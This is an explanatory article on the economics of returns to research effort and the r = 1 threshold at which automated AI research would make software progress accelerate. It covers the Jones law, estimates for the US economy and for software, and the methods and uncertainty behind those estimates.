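# Uncertainty about the returns to AI research effort and the r = 1 threshold for accelerating progress

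## What returns to research effort are

Returns to research effort measure how much a technology improves as people put more work into improving it. Economists who study growth write the measure as r, the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the effort spent on it so far. The measure has become important in debates about artificial intelligence because AI systems may come to do AI research themselves. Better AI software would then add research effort, which would improve the software further. Whether this feedback loop speeds up or slows down depends largely on r. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking on safety, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider a runaway loop of this kind plausible and warn that it would leave very little calendar time to notice problems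 and react to them.

The returns to research effort, r, measure how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For example, a baker has spent 100 hours trying out new tins, doughs and temperatures, and her one oven yields ten loaves an hour. She then spends another 100 hours, which doubles her cumulative effort. If the oven now yields 20 loaves an hour, efficiency has doubled once and r is 1. If it yields 40, efficiency has doubled twice and r is 2. If it yields about 14, efficiency has risen by half a doubling (a factor of 1.4, the square root of two) and r is 0.5.

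She will need another 200 hours to double her total effort again, and 400 more for the doubling after that. So if she tinkers for the same few hours every week, her percentage gains will shrink, even with a high r. Steady percentage growth requires more and more effort, and much of what follows depends on where that extra effort could come from.

For AI, the counterpart of loaves per oven-hour is software efficiency, A, which is how much a fixed amount of computing achieves thanks to better algorithms, training methods and data. Research effort, E, is the input to research. Depending on the study, E may be measured by the number of researchers, the money spent or the number of tests run.

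### The Jones law

The formula behind r goes back to the economist Charles Jones. Growth models of the early 1990s, with Paul Romer's of 1990 as the standard example, implied that a country with more researchers would grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified version of Romer's model to fit it. In the notation common today, the law for how A changes over time is

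(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

In words, the growth rate of A equals a constant θ, times A to the power −β, times E to the power λ.

A field with a larger constant θ (theta) moves faster, but θ does not affect whether progress eventually speeds up or slows down.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly more simultaneous effort raises the speed of progress. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, perhaps because many of them are working toward the same discovery. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes", and it seems to be common. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods from the research institute Epoch AI, cites a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs.

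The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly progress becomes harder as A rises. Each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given amount of effort can produce if β is 1, and cuts it to an eighth if β is 3. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find, and if β is negative, each discovery makes the next one easier. Romer's model is the special case in which β is 0 and λ is 1, so a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth in it forever.

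It remains to see why r is λ divided by β. Suppose A grows at a steady percentage rate, g_A, and effort at a steady rate, g_E. The left side of the law is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. But rising A pulls the right side down at a rate of β · g_A, while rising E pushes it up at a rate of λ · g_E. The two have to cancel:

λ · g_E = β · g_A, and therefore g_A / g_E = λ / β = r

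A ratio of growth rates is also a ratio of doublings. If effort doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is 2. Cumulative effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort when growth is steady, so this matches the baker's version of the definition. (The two can come apart when effort stays flat and λ is not 1. In that case r means the ratio λ/β.)

The equation also explains why Jones concludes in his abstract that an economy's long-run growth rate depends partly on population growth. Long-run growth equals r times the growth rate of research effort, and if effort means human researchers, their number cannot grow faster than the population indefinitely.

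Two technologies with the same r can respond differently to extra effort at first. Suppose one has a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.5, and the other has a λ of 0.8 and a β of 1, so r is 0.8 for both. A sudden, permanent tenfold increase in effort initially makes the first improve about 2.5 times as fast and the second about 6.3 times as fast. The second then slows down more sharply as its A rises. In the long run only the ratio of λ to β matters, so both reach an efficiency about 6.3 times (10^0.8) what they would have had at the old level of effort.

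### The estimate for the US economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to quantify the law. The 2017 working paper of the same title, also by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, defines research productivity as the growth rate of A divided by the number of researchers. This ratio is constant in Romer's model, but in the data it falls in nearly every case the economists examined.

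For the economy as a whole, A is total factor productivity, the output a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital. To measure E, Bloom and colleagues took national spending on "intellectual property products", most of which is research and development, and divided it by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. Since the 1930s this number has risen 23-fold, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. At that rate research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

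The working paper puts β for the economy at 3.4. Erdil and colleagues report that the published version puts it at about 3.1, assuming λ is 1, which gives an r of about 0.32. At that value, doubling research effort raises productivity by about 25%, and doubling productivity takes nearly nine times the effort.

Research productivity can fall quickly even where r is high, as it did in computer chips. Bloom and colleagues find that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and that research productivity in the field fell by 6.8% a year. But density grew by about 35% a year, so β is only 0.2, which makes r about 5 when λ is 1. Research productivity fell so quickly because the industry kept adding researchers and so used up the easier ideas sooner. At the other end of the range, one of the two series for corn yields has a β of 7.2,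 or an r of about 0.14. Because r varies so much between technologies, the economy-wide figure is a poor guide to any single one, including AI software.

### How firm the number is

Erdil and colleagues reran the economy-wide estimate using the 2020 paper's yearly data from 1948 to 2014 and a version of the law that allows for random noise. They found an r of about 0.25, compared with the earlier estimate of 0.32. At 0.25, doubling productivity takes sixteen times the effort, rather than nine times.

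A **standard error** measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers collected new data and repeated the calculation. In the replication, β is 5.42 with a standard error of about 2.5, and λ is 1.33 with a standard error of about 0.8, so the data provide little information about either exponent alone. Their ratio is estimated much more precisely, at 0.251 with a standard error of 0.056. Productivity and research effort rose so closely together that the data can show how fast one grew relative to the other, but can't separate how much additional researchers help from how quickly ideas get harder to find.

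A **confidence interval** is a range produced by a method that would cover the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, often 90% or 95%. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from about 0.14 to 0.36. The range is approximate because the distribution that Erdil and colleagues obtained has a heavier tail on the low side. The 95% describes how often the method succeeds over many samples, not the probability that r lies in this particular range, though people often read it that way.

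Assigning a probability to a range of values for r requires the Bayesian approach, which starts from a **prior**. A prior is a probability distribution over the possible values of r, chosen before looking at the data. The baker, with no records, might think r is equally likely to be above or below one, and that very high or very low values are unlikely.

Her **posterior** is the distribution she holds after updating the prior on the data. The prior hardly affects it when she has years of good records, but after a single measurement it still depends a good deal on the prior, and a colleague with a different prior could reach a different answer from the same measurement.

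A **credible interval** is a range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. Given the model and the prior, a 90% credible interval contains r with 90% probability. Authors do not always distinguish credible intervals from confidence intervals. Erdil and colleagues, for example, write "posterior confidence intervals" for ranges that are, strictly speaking, credible intervals.

None of these figures accounts for the possibility that the model uses the wrong variables, and the economy-wide estimate shows how much that can matter. Erdil and colleagues obtained its standard error of 0.056 by refitting the model to 100 resampled versions of the data and excluding the six in which λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. With those six included, the standard error of r rises to 17.4. A formal test could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that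 this measure of research effort has no effect on productivity (the p-value was 0.13, above the customary cut-off of 0.05). It is reasonable to believe that the number of researchers, counted in this way, drives productivity, but these data do little to establish it, so anyone who trusts the estimate of 0.25 or 0.32 has to believe it on other grounds.

Other critics question the measurements. Alexey Guzey and co-authors argued in 2021 that the 2020 paper's findings do not hold under other reasonable ways of counting research input, and Erdil and colleagues think the weak statistical link strengthens this criticism. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* questions the measure of output, suggesting that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find. If so, total factor productivity misses some of what researchers discover, and the r of research itself would be higher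 than the measured r.

### From the economy to AI research

When humans do the research, productivity keeps growing even with an r of 0.3, as long as research effort keeps growing. For most of the last century, effort grew because more people went into research and governments and firms spent more on it, not because better technology by itself produced more researchers.

Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI might advance, considered what happens when AI systems do AI research. In the most dramatic outcome, better software alone produces self-sustaining acceleration, with no new computers or extra human researchers. This is known as a software intelligence explosion or "software singularity". Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article that accompanied the 2024 survey, credits Davidson with the latter term.

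In Epoch AI's model of this case, A is the amount of human-equivalent research that AI systems can do with a given quantity of computing. Total research effort is A multiplied by the stock of computers. Growth in effort now comes from A itself, whereas in Jones's economy it had to come from outside. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers do twice as much research. In this simplest model, progress speeds up if r is above one and slows down if it is below.

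The economy-wide estimates of r, 0.25 and 0.32, are both far below one, but they can't be assumed to apply to AI research because returns differ so much between fields such as corn and computer chips. Epoch AI therefore estimated r for software directly. In its best-documented case, the chess program Stockfish, r is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is too imprecise to exclude values above one. Its central estimates for four other kinds of software are above one, but most of their ranges extend well below it. The estimates therefore cluster around one, the value at which the simplest model changes its prediction, and few are precise enough to show whether r is above or below it.

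## How the value of r decides whether progress speeds up

When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c, research effort is E = cA. Putting cA in place of E in the Jones law gives

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · (cA)^λ = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Since θ and c^λ are constant, the growth rate changes only when A does. Better software adds research effort, which raises the growth rate with a strength of λ. But it also means that researchers have already found the easier ideas, which lowers the growth rate with a strength of β. The net effect has strength λ − β. Since β = λ/r, this equals λ · (1 − 1/r), which is negative when r is below one, zero when r is one and positive when r is above one.

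If r is below one, the growth rate falls as A rises. A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. With λ = 1 and the Stockfish estimate of r = 0.83, A eventually grows as roughly the fifth power of time, which is slower than any exponential.

If r is exactly one, the two effects cancel, so the growth rate stays at θ · c^λ and every doubling takes the same amount of time. Epoch AI calls this outcome a knife edge and discusses only the other two, "fizzle" (r below one) and "foom" (r above one), terms it takes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

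If r is above one, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells an early example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems take two years to double the speed of computers. The same systems now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is four years, however many doublings one adds. Ideas never get harder to find in Solomonoff's example. When they do, the doubling times shrink more slowly, but their sum is still finite as long as r is above one:

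time to divergence = (length of first doubling) / (1 − 2^(−(λ−β)))

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Most researchers take the date of divergence as a sign that the model must stop fitting before then. In 1960, for example, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population, and it diverged on 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li, Gao and colleagues noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) that world population was still finite.

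### How much the value of r matters in practice

When λ = 1, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). The table covers ten doublings in the model, a roughly thousandfold improvement in software. It gives times as multiples of how long the first doubling took.

| r | Growth rate after ten doublings, relative to the start (λ = 1) | Time taken by ten doublings (λ = 1) | Time to divergence (λ = 1) | Growth rate after ten doublings (λ = 0.5) | Time to divergence (λ = 0.5) |
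|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.24 | 20.6 | never | 0.49 | never |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 11.8 | never | 0.83 | never |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | never | 1 | never |
| 1.05 | 1.39 | 8.7 | 31 | 1.18 | 61 |
| 1.07 | 1.57 | 8.2 | 23 | 1.25 | 45 |
| 1.4 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 10.6 |

Progress fades in the long run if r is 0.95 and diverges if r is 1.05. But if the first doubling takes six months, software becomes a thousand times more efficient after 5.9 years at 0.95 and after 4.3 years at 1.05. At 1.05, divergence is then still about 11 years away. Whether r is just above or just below the threshold of one therefore makes little difference to the next several doublings. Over any period that a planner is likely to care about, progress at 1.05 is far more like progress at 0.95 than progress at 1.4.

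*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the same point with a more general model, in terms of cumulative research. Each extra percent of cumulative research changes the growth rate by r − 1 percent, after allowing for duplicated work. At an r of 1.05, doubling all the research ever done speeds up growth by about 3.5%.

With r fixed, a smaller λ brings the growth rates in the table closer to their starting value and delays divergence, but it doesn't change the type of long-run growth. For example, halving λ also halves β and the difference between them, so the time to divergence nearly doubles.

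In a September 2026 policy paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues work through an example with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. These values are averages of central estimates for three fields of AI research, and they make r about 1.39. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.31 and takes 76% as long as the one before. Assuming that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, they find that progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

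A λ of 1.40 is high, though. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, the opposite of "stepping on toes". The pace depends substantially on λ as well as r. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5.

Even if both exponents are right, the tenfold figure may be unreliable because the model reaches it shortly before growth diverges. Whenever r is above one, the model's growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before divergence. It doubles halfway to divergence and reaches ten times its starting value nine-tenths of the way there. In the example, divergence comes at 19 months, two months after the tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues warn that the model breaks down in the limit, because researchers have to solve some problems one after another and hardware speed is limited. They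 add that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year.

Random variation makes the date of divergence harder to predict, even when r is known exactly. Li and colleagues study a version of the model in which improvements arrive at random moments, and more often as A rises if r is above one. The threshold is still one. With the same exponents and improvements that each double A, divergence occurs between 10 and 32 months in 90% of cases.

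They also work out how many improvements an observer must see to tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5% error rate. Their observer knows the starting rate, sees each improvement as it happens and knows how much each would speed up the next. Even with these advantages, she needs nine doublings, which take 17 months on average and leave less than two months before divergence. If progress comes in steps of 1% instead, she needs 130 steps but can decide after about seven months, ten months before divergence. For r = 1.05 and λ = 1, their formula gives a little over 30 doublings, or more than a billionfold improvement in software.

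When r is just above one, divergence also takes a very long time. Li and colleagues used a probability distribution for r with 90% of its mass between about 0.7 and 2.1, and looked only at the part above one, where divergence is certain. Half of those cases diverge within a year and a half, but 15% take more than five years and 7% take more than ten. The average wait is infinite because the distribution includes values of r arbitrarily close to one. The distribution is illustrative, so these percentages are not a forecast.

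### Speed and acceleration

Progress can be slowing down and still be much faster than it was before automation. Suppose that software efficiency has been doubling every six months, and automation then raises research effort tenfold. If λ is 1, progress immediately becomes ten times as fast. From then on AI systems do all the research, and r is 0.83, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Software efficiency still doubles about 9.5 times in the first year, compared with twice a year before automation, and at the end of that year progress is 2.6 times as fast as it was before automation. Progress takes a little over three years to fall back to its old pace. By then software is about 76,000 times as efficient as it was when automation began, compared with about 80 times if the old pace had continued.

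An r below one therefore doesn't rule out a few years of dramatic progress, but how far below one it is matters a great deal. With an r of 0.32, the estimate for the US economy, the same tenfold boost wears off in under four months, and A doubles only 2.3 times in the first year. Conversely, with an r of 1.05 and no initial boost, A has to double 21 times before progress is twice as fast as at the start.

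In ordinary speech, "acceleration" often just means a higher speed. Anthropic uses it this way in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), where it tests for a "sustained 2x AI-attributable acceleration", meaning progress at twice the speed it would have without AI's contribution. Under the Jones law, reaching that speed takes twice the research effort if λ is 1 and four times the effort if λ is 0.5, regardless of r. In the example with an r of 0.83, progress stays above twice the old pace for about 17 months, which many people would call sustained, although it slows down throughout. The test is reasonable for a company worried about having too little time to react. But a result of 2x, or even 5x, does not measure r, because that requires knowing how the speed changes as software improves while computers and human effort stay the same.

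In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. The paper defines a "reproduction number" for AI research, by analogy with epidemics, as the strength of the feedback from better AI to further research divided by the rate at which research gets harder. In the simplest model, with capability measured as the logarithm of A, this number is λ/β, which equals r. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above one, and die away if it is below. More money, researchers or computers speed up progress without changing the number. Fast progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-amplifying loop, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold can look like ordinary progress.

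Burtsev's simulated scenarios illustrate both points. In one, the number stays below one throughout, but feedback still makes AI reach human level in about year 21 instead of year 24, and a much more capable level in year 74 instead of year 96. In another, the number rises slightly above one and drops back well before AI reaches human level in year 13. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to produce different types of behaviour, and no data yet determine its value, so the dates only show what the assumptions imply.

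Ord argues that if AI made everything happen ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve of progress, the world would get a decade of progress every year, along with many of the dangers people associate with an intelligence explosion.

### Does research effort rise in step with efficiency?

The threshold of exactly one depends on the assumption that E = cA, which means that doubling A doubles research effort. Chan and colleagues examine this assumption for two kinds of progress.

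The first is greater efficiency in running AI systems. If A measures how little computing an AI system needs to do a given piece of work, the assumption follows almost directly from arithmetic, because the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers when each needs half the computing.

The other is better capability. Here A measures how little computing it takes to train a system to a given level, so a higher A lets a company train a more capable system on the same computers. The number of automated researchers stays the same, but each is better at the job. E = cA then holds only if doubling A is worth exactly as much as doubling the number of researchers, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable". One reason they give that capability could be worth more is that a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

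The threshold for r depends on how strongly research effort E responds to A. Suppose that E rises in proportion to A^η, so that doubling A multiplies research effort by 2^η. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(ηλ−β), and progress speeds up if r is above 1/η. The threshold is 2 if η = 0.5 and about 0.67 if η = 1.5. The central estimates for software discussed so far are all close enough to 1 that a plausible change in η could move the threshold to the other side of any of them.

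According to Chan and colleagues, existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, whose link to research effort is uncertain, and nobody knows whether the returns for running efficiency are similar. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimates. Its estimate for computer vision concerns training efficiency and its estimate for reinforcement learning concerns how little data a system needs, so the r = 1 threshold has no exact meaning for either.

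The value of r also depends on the scale used to measure A. Squaring every value of A doubles r, because each doubling of the old measure becomes two doublings of the new one. It also halves η, which doubles the threshold, so whether progress speeds up doesn't change. But anyone who still compared the new r with one could reach the wrong conclusion. Running costs have a natural scale, the number of researchers that a given computer can support, but capability has no obvious one. Ord gives the example of chess, where ratings rise roughly linearly over time but the odds of beating a fixed opponent, computed from those ratings, rise exponentially.

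The assumption can also fail because AI cannot yet do every research task, or because researchers need computers to run experiments. The condition for acceleration can then become much stricter, as Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

### Delays in the loop

The simplest model also assumes that an improvement adds to research effort as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a company first has to build it into a new system, and Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more.

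Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to the equation, so that today's research effort depends on the software of, say, three months ago. Progress then cannot diverge in finite time, whatever the value of r. Research effort over the next three months depends only on software that already exists, so progress in that period is finite. The same is true of every later three-month period, and any date is a finite number of periods away, so total progress by then is finite too.

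A delay removes the infinity, but when r is above one, progress still grows faster than any exponential. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by r over each delay period. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the logarithm doubles about every six months, so a thousandfold improvement becomes millionfold half a year later. With the same delay and an r of 1.05, that step takes about three and a half years. The threshold stays at r = 1, and Burtsev likewise finds that a delay limits how fast improvements can build on each other without changing whether they do.

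Ord arrives at the same result by treating progress as a series of rounds, in each of which AI systems build their successors. A can diverge only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, so the length of a round, which he calls the generation time, must shrink toward zero quickly enough. Halving the generation time each round is quick enough. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time is infinite. When the generation time shrinks too slowly, A cannot diverge in a finite period, however large the gains per round.

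Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink indefinitely. Some loops are quick, such as an AI agent rewriting the software tools around it in seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system and probably run out of gains soon. Chan and colleagues mention possible ways around long training runs, such as repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, but say it is unclear how far these can go. If generation times reach a floor and each round still multiplies A by the same factor, growth stops accelerating and becomes exponential, possibly much faster than before.

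### Ceilings on efficiency

No piece of software can become infinitely efficient, so r cannot stay above one forever. Chan and colleagues make this point and add that nobody knows how much progress is possible before these limits take effect. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes such a slowdown will happen. Its *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* examines how much progress the loop delivers before then.

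Burtsev's model includes the ceiling by making research harder without limit as capability approaches a maximum. His reproduction number therefore falls below one before capability reaches the maximum, however strong the feedback is. Self-amplification then ends, but the gains already made remain. In his most extreme scenario, the step from human-level AI to the much more capable level takes less than six months, compared with 72 years without feedback, and the feedback loop weakens soon afterwards.

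The remaining room for software improvement can matter more than whether r is above or below 1. Suppose software efficiency can double only ten more times and r stays constant until then. If λ is 1 and r is 1.05, progress never exceeds 1.4 times its initial speed. If r is 1.4 instead, it reaches about seven times that speed. With an r of 0.83 and a tenfold initial speed-up, the ten doublings would take little more than a year.

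Burtsev's maximum applies to one research paradigm, such as a particular type of neural network. A new architecture could raise it and push the reproduction number above one again. Ord thinks such changes limit what any measurement can establish, because divergence depends on how progress responds to A at every level A could ever reach, and researchers can observe only the levels reached so far. He would count returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion and returns below it as some evidence against one. He would also track whether returns rise or fall as software improves.

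## Methods for estimating r and its interval

Estimating r requires a record of efficiency, A, and a record of the research effort, E, that went into improving it. Good pairs of records are rare. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of artificial light among their cases because the economist William Nordhaus had already compiled a price series. But light became cheaper through research on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs, LEDs and other things, and they did not know how to add up all that effort, so they left the case out, along with others that had the same problem.

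Erdil and colleagues describe four ways to estimate r from two such records. The choice depends mainly on how many measurements of A exist. The Jones law has three unknown constants (θ, λ and β), and determining them all takes at least four measurements of A, even without random variation.

### Dividing the growth rates

The simplest method is to divide the average growth rate of A by that of E, which requires only the first and last value of each. US productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by 5.15%, so the ratio is 0.27. This is close to the 0.25 that Erdil and colleagues obtained from the full yearly record.

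The ratio equals r when growth is steady. To see what happens otherwise, take the logarithm of both sides of the Jones law and work out how fast each side changes. With g_A and g_E for the growth rates of A and E, this gives

(yearly percentage change in g_A) = λ · g_E − β · g_A

and, after dividing by β · g_E and rearranging,

g_A / g_E = r − (yearly percentage change in g_A) / (β · g_E)

The last term is zero only if g_A is constant. The ratio is higher than r if progress is slowing down and lower if progress is speeding up.

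A slight slowdown in the growth of A can cause a large error in the estimate of r. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so r is 0.5, and effort grows by 10% a year. If A grows by 10% this year and 9.5% next year, the ratio of A's growth to effort's growth is 1 this year, twice the true value of r. Few records are precise enough to reveal such a small decline. A rough check is to compute the ratio separately for the first and second halves of the period. If the two ratios differ, growth was not steady.

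When effort does not grow at all, the ratio is infinite whatever the value of r. Suppose the same team doubles a program's efficiency in one year and takes two more years to double it again. Adding up the Jones law over time gives an equation that holds whether or not growth is steady:

(A₂^β − A₀^β) / (A₁^β − A₀^β) = (total of E^λ from time 0 to time 2) / (total of E^λ from time 0 to time 1)

The right side is 3 here, because the team had worked for one year at the first doubling and three years in total at the second. With A at 1, 2 and 4, the left side simplifies to 2^β + 1, so β must be 1. But the team's record contains no information about λ, because effort never changed. The value of r is 1 if λ is 1, and 0.5 if λ is 0.5.

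An analyst who knows λ from another source can use this equation to find β. Erdil and colleagues prefer it to Bloom and colleagues' shortcut, which assumes a value for λ and then compares how far research productivity fell with how far A rose. The shortcut is off by only a few percent for the US economy, but the error can be larger when the data are so noisy that the analyst must average over long periods. When λ is unknown, the simple ratio works best if effort rose throughout and λ is large, because recent effort then outweighs all earlier effort.

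Any error in either growth rate carries over in full to the ratio. For example, estimates of Chinese productivity growth between 1978 and 2004 range from about zero to 3.6% a year, depending largely on which GDP series the economist uses. The lowest estimate would make r about zero. The method is still used because it needs little data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* relies on it for its central estimate, and states as a condition that both growth rates were constant over the period.

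### Regression on logarithms

A longer record makes it possible to estimate λ and β separately. In logarithms, the Jones law is approximately a straight-line relationship:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β · log A + λ · log E + error

An ordinary regression finds the constants that best fit this equation, and r is λ divided by β. Roughly, the regression estimates λ by comparing periods with similar A but different effort, and β by comparing periods with similar effort but different A.

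Regression requires measurements close enough together that effort barely changes between them, and A has to rise every time. The logarithm of A's growth rate is minus infinity if A stays flat and undefined if A falls. US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues could not use regression for it. Longer intervals would hide the falls, but effort would change too much within each one.

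Regression also gives imprecise estimates when A and E rise together, because there are then hardly any periods in which one differs and the other is similar. This is why the standard errors of λ and β are large in the US estimate, where the correlation between log productivity and log effort is 0.974. That correlation multiplies the effective sample size by 1 − 0.974², so the 66 yearly observations are equivalent to about three for telling λ and β apart.

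Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, ran a regression of this type on 136 computer-vision experiments from published papers. They measured technology by the odds of a correct answer, so an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 90% raises A from 4 to 9. They divided effort into the computing power behind each model and the research talent of its authors, which they inferred from publication records. They found that 1% more computing goes with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more talent with 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress.

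These results are evidence about λ, but they can't provide an estimate of r. All teams working in the same year can build on the same published ideas, so Besiroglu and colleagues use a separate constant for each year to represent the level of technology. This avoids measuring that level, but it also removes the information needed to estimate β. λ could also be lower for the whole field than in this comparison between teams. If two teams make the same discovery, the regression gives each full credit, although the field has advanced only once.

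### Maximum likelihood with random progress

Measurements that stay flat or fall are no longer a problem if the model treats progress as partly random. One version of the Jones law that does so is

dA/A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ · dt + s · A^(−β/2) · E^(λ/2) · dW

Here dt is a short stretch of time, dW is a random shock that is as likely to be negative as positive, and s sets the size of the shocks. The first term is the ordinary Jones law. In the second term, extra effort has the same effect on luck as extra time. If twice as many researchers get through two months of work in one month, they also have two months' worth of good and bad luck. Good and bad luck partly cancel out, so their net effect grows only with the square root of time, which is why the exponents in the second term are halved.

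Maximum likelihood finds the values of the constants that make the observed data most probable under the model. The standard errors come from refitting the model to resampled data, as Erdil and colleagues did for US productivity.

This method makes the best use of a long record, but it depends on describing the randomness correctly. One version of the model treats the randomness as independent for each unit of effort, while another treats it as shared by all the effort at a given moment. Theory does not settle which is right, and Erdil and colleagues find that the choice substantially affects λ, β and r.

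An analyst can check a fitted model by simulating it and comparing the results with the real record, but this check is weak. Simulated histories of US productivity look much like the actual one, even though the data could not rule out that research effort has no effect (a λ of zero). A stricter check is to fit the model to the early part of the record, with and without an effect of effort, and see which version better predicts the rest.

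### The chess program Stockfish

Stockfish is one of the strongest chess programs, and its developers publish unusually detailed results. They estimate how much each new version gains in Elo, the standard rating scale for playing strength, and have also measured how much the program gains from extra computing time. Erdil and colleagues used the second measurement to convert a gain of D points into an efficiency factor of e^(D/143). A version that is 99 points stronger on the same computer therefore counts as twice as efficient, because the old version would need about twice the computing time to play as well.

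The measure of effort, E, is the number of tests run each day on Fishtest, the shared platform where developers try out proposed changes. The data include a daily record of E and 255 data points for A.

In 2020, Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions, and its efficiency jumped. A jump this large is practically impossible if shocks follow a normal distribution, and assuming that distribution can bias the estimates of λ and β. Erdil and colleagues instead used a distribution that allows occasional large jumps, but jumps like the one in 2020 are still uncommon in simulations of the fitted model.

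Their best fit has a λ of 0.392 (standard error 0.079) and a β of 0.476 (standard error 0.066), so r is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. Doubling the number of tests makes progress about 31% faster. In the long run, doubling effort multiplies efficiency by about 1.8. The range within two standard errors of the estimate for r is about 0.53 to 1.12, which includes 1.

Here the data provide some evidence that effort matters. If tests had no effect on progress, a difference in fit this large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data, with and without an effect of effort. The version with an effect made the remaining 20% about 16 times as probable. They describe this as weaker evidence than they would like, and think that further controls or a different model could overturn it. They also had to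 include the 2020 jump in the first 80%, because otherwise the comparison would mostly have depended on which version made large jumps more likely.

Tests grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%, so the simple ratio is 2.4, nearly three times the full model's estimate. According to the fitted model, tests growing at 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. The other 36 percentage points came from easier early gains or good luck, and using the ratio assumes that these could continue indefinitely. An analyst with only the two growth rates would have concluded that r for computer chess is far above one.

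The standard error of 0.15 does not include errors in converting Elo to computing time. If a doubling of computing time were worth 82 points instead of 99, the same rating gains would represent more doublings of efficiency, and r would be 1.0. A modest conversion error could therefore matter as much as the statistical noise.

### Bayesian updating on a single growth rate

For most kinds of software, the only available figure is the average growth rate of A over a decade or two. Many combinations of λ, β and θ fit that one number equally well, so maximum likelihood has no unique answer. An analyst who sets a prior for each constant can still shift weight toward the combinations that make the observed growth more probable.

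Erdil and colleagues estimated r for four fields: computer vision (recognizing objects in images), reinforcement learning efficiency (how few trials a system needs to learn by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once), and linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints such as a limited budget). They measured effort by the number of different authors publishing on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of research papers.

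λ and β have the same prior, a half-Cauchy distribution, which allows only positive values and has a very long tail. Its median is 1, and 90% of its probability lies between 0.08 and 12.7. The implied prior for r also has a median of 1, so before the data are considered, r is as likely to be above 1 as below it. 90% of the probability for r lies between 0.027 and 37.5.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | Ratio of growth rates | Posterior median of r | 90% credible interval |
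|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The doubling times for authors follow from the other growth figures in the table.

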